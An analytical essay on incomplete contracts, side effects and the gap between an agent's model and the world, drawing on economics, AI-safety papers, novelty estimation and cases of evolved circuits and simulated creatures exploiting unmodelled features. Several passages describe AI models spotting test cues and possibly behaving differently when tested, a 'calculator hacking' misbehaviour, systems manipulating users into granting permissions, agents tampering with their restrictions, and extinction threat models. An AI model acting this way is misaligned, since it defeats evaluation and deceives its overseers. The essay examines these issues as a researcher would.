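In harder cases, the contract must also discourage the parties from lying about their payoffs. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate a standard method with an example from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore. A good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality turns out to be high and 10 if it turns out to be low. Both parties know the quality, but a court cannot tell. The buyer announces the quality and pays the matching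 price.

If the buyer says "low", the seller may challenge this. The buyer then pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives both the fine and the price. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good. Suppose the good is really worth 14. Buying it for 6 leaves the buyer 8, which is better than a half chance of the good, worth 7. He therefore buys it, the challenge succeeds, and he ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, whereas honesty would have left him with 0. If the good is worth only 10, he does better to refuse, so the seller would lose by challenging him.

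Using methods of this kind, Maskin and Tirole prove that under certain conditions, parties who cannot describe future events do as well as parties who can. In one exception, a worker makes a widget whose quality depends on effort and luck. The widget is blue if he works hard and red if he shirks. Nobody cares about the colour, but a contract that mentioned it could reward effort and protect him from bad luck. If nobody foresees the colours, his pay has to depend on the quality, so he bears the risk. A feature that nobody values can therefore be worth listing as evidence of something else.

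Aghion and colleagues show that the method for keeping people honest in their example breaks down if the parties are even slightly unsure of the good's value. Suppose the seller misjudges the quality about once in 100 times, and the buyer only once in 10,000. If buyers were always honest, a seller who heard "low" would trust the buyer's better information over her own and would not challenge the buyer. A buyer who thought the good was worth 14 could then say "low" and pay 10.

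People don't always behave as the theory requires either. In a laboratory experiment, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues found that this type of mechanism often failed to produce honest reports even when both sides knew the good's value (*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*). Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that large fines provoked retaliation against legitimate challenges. They also developed a mechanism that achieved high rates of honesty, so these experiments are stronger evidence against heavy fines than against contracts based on payoffs.

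In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and Moore answer Maskin and Tirole's criticism by arguing that the parties may renegotiate. If a fine goes to an outsider, for example, both parties gain by cancelling it and sharing the money. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin replies that the parties could replace the fine with a bet between them, in which each is equally likely to win or lose a large sum. The bet deters a party who dislikes risk, and the other party gains nothing from it on average.

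Forecasting payoffs is a more serious difficulty for a designer, and Maskin accepts that it may be too much to expect of real people. Tirole (1999) identifies a tension in the economic literature between assuming that people are rational and assuming that they find it costly to foresee or describe events. One can therefore read the theorem as a criticism of economists' models for combining these assumptions, and Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that such costs matter in reality.

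An insurer can sometimes forecast payoffs without describing events. For example, it might use past claims to estimate what household robots will cost their owners in breakages, without knowing what will break. The estimate helps to pay for the damage but not to prevent it. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the parties learn the details before they choose the final action, whereas a robot's owner may not learn that a glass door matters until the robot has hit it.

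### Terms that nobody wrote down

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI agent's objective to a contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. They consider such a contract largely unattainable for AI agents, as it is for people. Designers can't think of everything, and may decide that thinking of more isn't worth the effort. They may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

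Strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a designer may need to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed if there is no reliable way to reward cooperation with other drivers. The designer can do this without listing everything the objective omits, but must know that something important is missing and that the rewarded task competes with it.

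Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal starts from a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its objective covers only boxes. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel bad. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like hers implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult the laws and customs that supply these terms.

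They think that building a community's particular norms into a robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. A general rule against disturbing things would not be enough either. If a robot breaks a vase while moving boxes of medical equipment that injured people urgently need, people may not care about the vase. But the injured people may care if they hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will delay their recovery.

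Since 2018, language models have learned a great deal about human customs from text, and a current model would very likely advise walking round the vase. But knowing customs helps an agent only with things it has noticed. A worker who hasn't seen a glass door may walk into it, however well she knows how to behave in other people's houses.

### Narrowing the environment

A designer can also change the environment so that the agent's model has less to cover. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Philip Agre and Ian Horswill described how people simplify their activities by maintaining conventions in their surroundings. If everyone in a household returns clean cups to the same shelf, for example, a cook does not have to keep track of each cup or check whether it is clean. A robot in that kitchen could use an equally simple model, as long as everyone kept to the convention.

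Companies arrange workplaces for robots in the same way. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report that Amazon improved its warehouse robots' performance by changing the layout, covering skylights to reduce glare, and repositioning air-conditioning units to blow to the side. These changes can help even if the robots' models don't include glare.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method of environment shaping applies this idea to side effects. The robot plans its task and shows the user examples of what it would do. The user estimates the harm and chooses from a fixed set of changes to the room. Suppose pushing boxes over a rug does 8 points of damage. Rolling up the rug prevents all of it and takes 1 point of effort, for a net benefit of 7. Covering the rug with a sheet prevents 6 points of damage and takes 2 points of effort, for a net benefit of 4. The user therefore tries rolling up the rug,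 and the robot plans again. The user keeps the change if it reduces the harm and the robot can still do its job within an agreed loss of performance.

The method relies on the user to notice the damage and think of ways to prevent it. It also puts the robot's task ahead of avoiding side effects, so Saisubramanian and Zilberstein restrict it to harms that are not critical to safety.

Companies that run driverless cars can narrow the environment by choosing where and when the cars operate. An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed a driving system, such as certain streets in dry weather. If the domain excludes snow, the engineers do not have to model how the car brakes on it. But the car or its operator must recognize when it starts to snow and have a safe way to respond. The domain is also a short list of features, and anything not on the list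 can still vary. For example, a car restricted to dry streets in Boston may still encounter gulls.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, recommend limiting what AI systems can access as well as where people deploy them. They distinguish between affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions, which determine how it may use them. A connection to a company's files is an affordance, and the system might have permission to read the files but not to delete them. The researchers endorse the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires.

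Limiting what an agent can do can shrink the model gap without adding anything to the model. A metal spoon missing from a robot's model matters less if the robot cannot use a microwave oven. Similarly, an agent that cannot delete files cannot delete an important one by mistake, so its designer does not need to know which files are important.

The designer still needs to know what the permitted actions can do. Stix and colleagues advise considering every action that an affordance could enable and its negative consequences, which may take a list as long as the one the designer hoped to avoid. Even five permitted commands allow 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible sequences of ten. A command's effects also depend on the surroundings. An agent that can only write files to one folder could still cause damage if another program runs whatever appears there.

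Restricting access can also stop an agent from doing its job, as unannounced changes did in the terminal experiments by Singh and colleagues. Failing to finish a task may be safer than deleting the wrong file, but it gives people a reason to grant more access. Stix and colleagues expect the economic and strategic incentives to do so to grow, and warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting extra permissions. They do not quantify the risk, so their analysis does not establish how much safer a given restriction would make an agent.

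### Caution and feedback

An agent can also try to leave things as it found them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise an agent for making the world different from how it would have been without the agent. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own model, if a robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value and has a suitable objective, any improvement in its score is also an improvement for the person.

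Suppose the gardener gives the tomatoes 1 litre and the roses 5, leaving 4 litres unused. With the square-root values, the garden is worth 3.24. The robot can raise this to 4.47 by giving the spare water to the tomatoes, without touching the roses' share. But if the gardener gives the tomatoes 1 litre and the roses 9, there is no spare water, and the robot cannot improve the garden without taking water from the roses.

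A rule against changing anything the objective omits does not require a list of those things, but applying the rule might. A program that adds up changes to the features in its model will count a broken vase only if the model includes vases. The total also depends on how the model describes the world. Fodor defines a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. If the model records which particles are fridgeons, switching off the refrigerator changes all of them, so the program counts it as a vastly larger disturbance than breaking a vase.

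An agent can learn a penalty from people's complaints instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the agent reduces side effects as much as it can without losing more than a set amount of performance, called the slack. If the fastest route takes 15 minutes and the slack is 5 minutes, a car may choose a route of up to 20 minutes to avoid splashing pedestrians. It would not choose a 25-minute route, however much less splashing that route caused, so the method is unsuitable for serious harms.

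Feedback is less useful if the agent's model lacks the feature that causes the harm. Suppose a robot does not represent rugs, and its owner deducts 10 points whenever it pushes a box over one. If half of the rooms have rugs and the robot cannot otherwise tell the rooms apart, it can learn only an average penalty of 5 points. It will be too cautious in rooms without rugs and not cautious enough in rooms with them.

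In an earlier approach, from 2018, Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan asked designers to write a separate objective for each of several environments, instead of one that worked in all of them. Their program treated these objectives as evidence of what the designer wanted and inferred one objective for all the environments. In user studies with simple grid worlds and a robot arm, writing separate objectives was faster and easier than writing a single one, and it produced better results. But if none of the environments contains a rug, the separate objectives provide no evidence about how much rugs matter.

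Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks on the robot regularly and changes its objective. They prove that this can guarantee improvement if the objective always includes the attributes that currently give the person the most extra value for the resources they use. The robot must also not waste resources or change the world too quickly between checks.

Suppose the gardener gives the tomatoes 1 litre and the roses 9, so the garden is worth 4. Extra water now helps the tomatoes more than the roses, so it makes sense to count only the tomatoes for a while. If the robot moves one litre a day from the roses to the tomatoes, the garden's value peaks at 4.47 on the fourth day. An owner who checks that day can stop the robot or change its objective. By the eighth day the value is back to 4, and on the ninth it falls to 3.16.

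The robot's objective can be incomplete here, but the owner has to compare all the attributes to choose the right one. An owner who has forgotten about the roses will not know when to intervene. Even an attentive owner may intervene too late if the harm is sudden and irreversible, such as a broken vase.

### Switching the robot off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that might do any amount of damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score. If the designer wants the best guaranteed result and can assume nothing more about the robot's behaviour, the designer should switch it off immediately, which does no harm but achieves nothing. To do better, the designer has to assume something about how the robot will affect the omitted attributes, but does not have to name them all.

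Even switching off is safe only on the assumption, made in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, that the world stays as it is when the robot stops. A driverless car that shuts down in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision, and a robot arm that goes limp while holding hot tea will spill it. The designer therefore has to know enough about the surroundings to choose a safe way for the agent to stop.

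## What it would mean for the gap to widen

A designer who has learned how to stop a robot safely in one kitchen may be wrong about the next. One way to describe this worry is that the gap between the model and the world widens when an agent leaves its sandbox. That could mean any of four things:

- The model omits more consequential features.
- In any one interaction, the agent is more likely to meet a feature that the model omits.
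- The agent meets such features more often in total.
- The worst loss that an omitted feature can cause is larger.

An agent meets an omitted feature when the feature changes the outcome of the agent's actions. A feature can therefore be in the model gap for years without any agent meeting it. The table gives invented figures for a household robot whose designers tested it in one kitchen and are considering two ways of releasing it.

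| | Test kitchen | 10,000 ordinary homes | One cluttered home, no access to the cooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential features omitted | 30 | 300 | 60 |
| Chance of meeting one per task | 5% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Number of tasks | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Expected number of meetings | 100 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Worst loss | £200 | £300,000 | £50 |

Across the 10,000 homes, the model omits more features than it did in testing, the robot meets them more often in total, and the worst possible loss is now a house fire. But the chance of meeting one during a given task is lower, because the designers had deliberately filled the test kitchen with awkward objects. In the cluttered home, that chance is higher than in testing, but the robot does so little work there that it meets fewer omitted features in total. Without the cooker, the worst it can do is break a good teapot.

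### The argument that the gap must grow

There is a simple argument that moving to an open environment can never make the gap smaller. Suppose that every state of the test kitchen could also occur in an ordinary home. Suppose too that the robot can still follow every policy it could follow before, and that each policy leads to an equally good outcome from the same state. The proof takes two lines:

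1. If a feature is consequential in the test kitchen, two states there differ only in that feature and have different values under some policy the robot could follow.
2. Both states and the policy are also available in the home, with the same values, so the feature is consequential there too.

If the model has not changed, it still omits every consequential feature it omitted in the test kitchen. The worst loss cannot fall either, because the two states whose values differ most can still occur.

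*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains a closely related result. In this paper, a model is acceptable if using it to calculate values gives the same results as using the true environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states. Adding policies or functions to these sets can rule out models but can't make a rejected model acceptable. If the designer requires agreement for all policies and all functions, only a perfect model is acceptable, and the candidates may not include one.

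The two-line proof shows that the gap cannot shrink, but not that it grows. For the gap to grow, at least one omitted feature must become consequential for the first time.

This is likely in practice, because designers often build a sandbox by holding things constant. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer service agents, in which any tool that would change a record returns an invented response instead. A batch of 100 test conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught faults such as failed tool calls, but they don't cover delays, lasting changes to records or other side effects. In real use, a slow response from a refund tool might lead an agent to send the refund twice. The tool's response time could not have mattered in the simulation if the tool always answered at once.

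### Where the argument can fail

The first assumption, that everything in the sandbox also exists outside it, fails because sandboxes have artefacts of their own. A simulator that calculates movement in small time steps may let a fast-moving cup pass through a thin wall, because the cup is on one side at one step and on the other at the next. The wall's thickness then affects where the cup ends up in a way it never would in a home.

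Language models can often recognise such artefacts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of the model's behaviour came from tests or from real use. The copies labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. They relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, such cues affect its behaviour in the sandbox even if they hardly ever matter outside it.

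Designers can remove some artefacts. Williams and colleagues also used a language model to imitate the responses of software tools, drawing on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. They then asked a second model to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the first model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test would miss any artefact that the second model could not detect.

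The argument also assumes that the model stays the same. Suppose 50 features are consequential in the test kitchen and the robot's model includes 20 of them, so the gap is 30. In the 10,000 homes, 320 features are consequential, and the same model has a gap of 300. If the developers add 280 of the missing features, the gap falls to 20, which is smaller than it was in testing, even though more than six times as many features are consequential. However, someone has to discover those 280 features first, and a larger model is slower to use.

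The gap can also shrink if the robot loses abilities when it leaves the sandbox, such as access to the cooker.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument's count includes features that could matter but that the robot may never encounter. The position of a pipe inside a wall could matter to a robot that is able to drill into the wall. But if the robot only ever makes tea, leaving the pipe out of its model makes no practical difference. The number of omitted features is therefore a poor guide to danger without some estimate of how often the agent will encounter them.

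### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule for estimating how often new kinds of thing turn up, can help here. Suppose someone has drawn a sample from an urn of balls of many colours. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) studies the probability that the next ball has a colour not yet in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of colours that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of balls drawn. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good, cited in *STADS* (2018).

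Suppose the robot's designers have logged 2,000 anomalies, such as a stuck cup or a blocked door, and sorted them into kinds. If 120 of these are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a new kind is 120/2,000, or 6 per cent.

This works because each of the 120 one-off entries in the log would be new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999, and none of the remaining entries would be. An entry picked at random therefore has a 6 per cent chance of being one that would be new, and the next anomaly should have about the same chance of being new. If one task in 50 produces an anomaly, the chance that a task produces a new kind of anomaly is 0.12 per cent.

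The estimate does not require knowing which kinds are missing or how many there are. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error is at worst about 0.62 divided by the sample size. With 2,000 entries, the typical error is therefore less than two percentage points. An error of that size matters more when the true chance is small, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the estimate can remain wrong by a large factor even as the sample grows. It becomes proportionally accurate with more data if the frequencies of rare kinds follow a power law, as in the square-root example below.

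Software testers use the same estimate with fuzzers, which are programs that generate large numbers of inputs for the software under test. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has exposed an error so far, the chance of seeing something new is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. The first error would be something new, but most new things are not errors. *STADS* applies the limit only to errors within the fuzzer's search space. For example, a fuzzer that generates only dates before 2000 provides no evidence about how the software handles later dates.

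Predicting far ahead is also difficult. The Good–Toulmin estimate of how many new kinds will turn up in a further *t* × *n* observations is:

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

Here *n* is the number of observations so far and Φₖ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly *k* times. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the estimate performs well up to *t* = 1 but can become unstable beyond it. For example, suppose one kind has appeared five times in a log of 2,000 anomalies. That kind adds 1 to the estimated number of new kinds in the next 2,000 anomalies (*t* = 1), but 100,000 to the estimate for the next 20,000 (*t* = 10).

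### When the source changes

All these estimates assume that past and future observations are independent draws from one fixed source. Moving an agent from a sandbox to open use breaks this assumption. If the test kitchen produced 40 kinds of anomaly and each appeared 50 times, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind is zero. This may be about right for another day in the test kitchen, but the log contains no information about the chance of a new kind in a different setting, such as a kitchen on a ship.

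A designer can reduce the problem by sampling from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used other language models to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the rates with those after release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

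Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

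Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Ordinary conversations seem to change slowly enough between releases for old data to be useful. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same when a model gains substantially new abilities, since old conversations may give it no occasion to use them.

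The researchers counted kinds of misbehaviour rather than omitted features, but their results give some evidence of how often surprises occur. Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind they knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. They could easily have missed rarer kinds. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it.

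### Fewer surprises per task, more in total

Even with a fixed source, the total number of surprises can rise while the chance of a surprise falls. Suppose the designers sort every interaction by the kind of situation it involves, and have met √n kinds after *n* interactions. The chance that the next interaction is of a new kind is then about 1/(2√n). Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 interactions, this chance falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, while the number of kinds met rises from 100 to 1,000.

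This pattern arises when there is a long tail of rare kinds. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman's *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (2007) links it to a source in which the frequency of the *j*th most common kind is roughly proportional to 1/j² for rare kinds, so the 1,000th most common kind is 100 times as rare as the 100th. About half of the kinds met so far will have appeared only once. After 10,000 interactions, that is about 50 kinds, so the Good–Turing estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent, as expected.

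Gnedin and colleagues also explain that, for any fixed source, the number of kinds met grows more slowly than the number of observations. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind therefore falls towards zero in the long run, even if infinitely many kinds remain.

How often the robot surprises its owners depends on whether its designers add newly discovered kinds to the model. Suppose the model covers the 100 kinds met in the first 10,000 interactions. If the designers add each new kind when it first appears, the robot meets an unmodeled kind 900 times in the next 990,000 interactions. If they add none, the chance of meeting an unmodeled kind stays at 0.5 per cent per interaction, so the robot meets unmodeled kinds 4,950 times.

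Discoveries may also make further discoveries possible, in which case the source is no longer fixed. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) represent this in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* with an urn that gains new colours. After each draw, they return the ball with some extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more common. If the colour has never come up before, they also add several balls of entirely new colours, so there is more to discover.

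How quickly the number of colours drawn grows depends on the balance between extra copies and new colours. With two extra copies after every draw and two new colours after each discovery, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of draws. With two extra copies and four new colours, a quarter of all draws produce a new colour in the long run. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes an older urn model in which discoveries do not lead to others, and the number of colours grows only logarithmically. The table compares the three patterns as interactions increase from 10,000 to 1,000,000.

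| Growth in kinds met | Change in kinds met | Change in the chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.5 times as many | Falls to a hundredth |
| Square root | 10 times as many | Falls to a tenth |
| Proportional to use | 100 times as many | No change |

Tria and colleagues examined words in texts, songs played online, edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags attached to photographs and other things. In all four, the number of different items grew more slowly than the amount of activity, so new items became rarer. New items also came in clusters, as when someone discovers a musician and then plays several of their songs. A robot's surprises might cluster similarly after its owner first lets it into the garden. But these data record what was new to people, and novelty need not affect outcomes.

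### More use of the same system

Failures can accumulate even if the agent meets nothing new. If each interaction has a probability *p* of causing a certain failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent interactions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 interactions has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. In a million interactions after release, at least one failure is almost certain, even if neither the agent nor its environment has changed.

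Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They had a language model generate requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each request, they measured the probability that the model under test would give a particular harmful answer, even if it normally refused. They used the ten highest probabilities in the test set to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time.

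They also found that the chance of getting the harmful answer at least once could be high even when no single request was likely to produce it. But they drew the small and large sets from the same source, and they acknowledge that they did not study what happens when users start making different requests. Their method therefore accounts for the increase in total failures that comes from more use, but not for the move to a new environment.

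The expected loss from surprises also depends on how bad each one is, which these frequencies don't measure. Suppose the chance of meeting a new kind of situation in an interaction falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, but the average loss from one rises from £10 to £1,000 because the robot now works with expensive equipment. The expected loss per interaction rises from 5p to 50p.

### Building a sandbox with surprises in it

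A designer could try to learn about the worst losses by making the sandbox more like the world. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model must contain to be useful for evaluating the argument that almost any goal, pursued without limit, would lead to human extinction. For example, a model with a stationary Moon cannot test the argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. They take no position on whether the extinction argument is right.

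For the extinction argument, they conclude that the agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in the environment, and that some outcome must represent extinction. Human concerns cannot be simple labels, such as two actions called "help" and "harm". The environment must also contain at least one of the following:

- other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly to what the agent does
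- a way for the agent to copy itself
- restrictions on the agent that are themselves part of the environment, so that it might tamper with them
- dynamics that the agent's designer did not know about

An environment needs unknown dynamics to test the specific claim that a powerful agent would get round its restrictions by doing something nobody foresaw. An environment without them can still be informative about the argument as a whole.

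A rigorous analysis needs an environment simple enough for experts to find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are. Toy problems and some versions of poker are simple enough, but the real world is not. Kovarik and colleagues think that each of their conditions makes analysis harder, and suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk even if it is real.

There are partial solutions. Kovarik and colleagues point out that somebody could add important dynamics to an environment and keep them secret from the agent's designer. A colleague might hide a magnet under the worktop of the test kitchen and see what the robot does when a steel spoon will not lift. This tests the robot only against surprises the colleague could think of. Researchers can also run experiments in environments too complicated for proofs, though for the largest risks this might mean building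 the systems they are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues also leave open the possibility of dividing the question into smaller problems that are easier to analyse.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) calls for a test environment that is always too big for the agent, in line with the big world hypothesis. In such an environment, more capacity should always bring a substantial improvement, and the best possible agent of any finite size should never stop learning. The paper expresses the first requirement by making the smallest achievable prediction error roughly proportional to 1/cᵏ, where *c* is the agent's capacity and *k* is a positive number. If *k* is 1, an agent with ten times the capacity can make about a tenth of the error, but no finite capacity removes the error entirely.

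Their example is Rule 110, which is like the Game of Life but has a single row of black and white cells, so each cell has two neighbours instead of eight. The rule covers only eight cases, yet with an infinite row it can carry out any computation. In their experiment, a neural network saw 16 cells of a 32-cell row and predicted the colours of those 16 up to 16 steps ahead. Cells outside its view affected the visible cells at the edges first, then those further in. For the longer predictions, doubling the network's capacity roughly halved its error.

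Such a simulator is useful for studying how an agent copes with a model that always leaves something out, though the amount left out need not grow. Unlike the agent, the designer wrote the rule and knows every feature of the environment, but not everything that will follow from the rule. Nothing in the row of cells corresponds to a broken cup or an injured person, so the simulator cannot be used to find out which omissions would be harmful in a home.

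### Which kinds of widening to expect

If the open environment contains everything in the sandbox, and the model and the agent's abilities stay the same, moving the agent from the sandbox to the open environment cannot reduce the number of omitted consequential features or the worst possible loss. Both will probably rise, because sandboxes usually leave out things like slow tools, lasting side effects and other people. Developers and operators can reduce both to some extent. Developers can add features to the model, and an operator can make the worst loss smaller than it was in testing by removing the robot's access to the cooker.

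The chance per interaction need not rise. If the tests were easier than ordinary use, it will probably jump at first and then fall as developers correct the problems they find. If they correct nothing, or if every update gives the agent new abilities, it may stay high. If the tests were much harder than ordinary use, the chance could be lower than in testing from the first day.

The total number of encounters with omitted features can only increase as people use the agent. For a popular product, it will almost certainly exceed the number in testing, but the operator can influence how soon it does. In the square-root example, the first 10,000 interactions are 1% of the use and reveal 10% of the kinds of omitted features. A company that paused there could correct the model for those 100 kinds before releasing the robot more widely, but it still wouldn't know whether the most harmful kind was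 among the remaining 900.

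## What happened when systems left closed environments

Designers can only guess in advance which omissions from a model will matter, but they can study past cases in which one did. For each case, it helps to ask what the designers assumed, what was true, and whether the feature responsible was missing from their model, included with the wrong value, or known and ignored. The earliest cases happened in laboratories, where the designers thought they controlled everything relevant.

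### A chip that used more than its wiring

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer could set. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, controlled by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one, and each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, far too quickly to time such slow signals by itself.

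A program started with 50 random settings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second signals and scored the setting by the difference between the chip's average outputs for the two frequencies. It copied the best setting into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

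Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming performance, which left 32. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet performance collapsed when he fixed the output of one of them. He suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

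Engineers who design digital circuits treat each cell as a device that outputs 0 or 1. They know that neighbouring transistors affect one another, but they deliberately leave this out of their model. The model works because they also follow rules, such as synchronising the cells with a clock, that stop these effects from mattering. Thompson's program could choose settings that broke these rules, so more policies were available. The omitted features therefore began to matter, although neither the chip nor the room had changed.

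The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked throughout the 10°C range the chip had experienced during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip further with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output became unsteady. When he moved the best circuit to a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. But another circuit in the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

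As a remedy, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He accepted that nobody could test every combination of conditions. The plan also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to vary.

### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a similar experiment with ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The aim was to produce a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial.

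The scoring rule guarded against the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity by giving a circuit no credit for its frequency unless this was above 60 Hz. It had no similar provision for signals from the computers, which were missing from the designers' model. The rule also made the mistake more likely, because it rewarded a strong output even if it was noise. Layzell had found this necessary because transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so there would otherwise have been little for evolution to improve on at the start.

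Other circuits relied on other parts of the room. In earlier experiments, some stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them, because current had been flowing through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

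Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only what they consider relevant. Their own attempts support this: when they simulated a working oscillator with all the stray capacitance they expected, it failed to oscillate. Yet the circuit that had needed the oscilloscope did work in simulation when they represented the oscilloscope as a simple resistance. Once somebody had discovered the feature, adding it to the model was easy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overlook relevant features, but not that those features are beyond description, since physicists had been describing radio waves for more than a century.

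### Faults in simulated worlds

People can fail to understand a simulated world completely, even though they write all its rules. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs or virtual creatures on computers. In several of them, evolution produced something that exploited simulator faults nobody had noticed before.

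In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks to swim in simulated water. His simulator calculated movement in small steps, using an approximation that was accurate at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors at higher ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water impossibly fast. The simulator included motion but calculated it wrongly at speeds that Sims had not expected to matter.

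Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the floor between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the ground.

Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Controllers with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing.

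Sometimes the model left out something every expert knew. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point. The model didn't rule this out, presumably because nobody would have considered it. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

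Faults like these come from the simulator, and a simulated creature that swims by exploiting them would not swim in real water. The cases also show that a designer can write all the rules of a closed environment and still not know what can happen in it.

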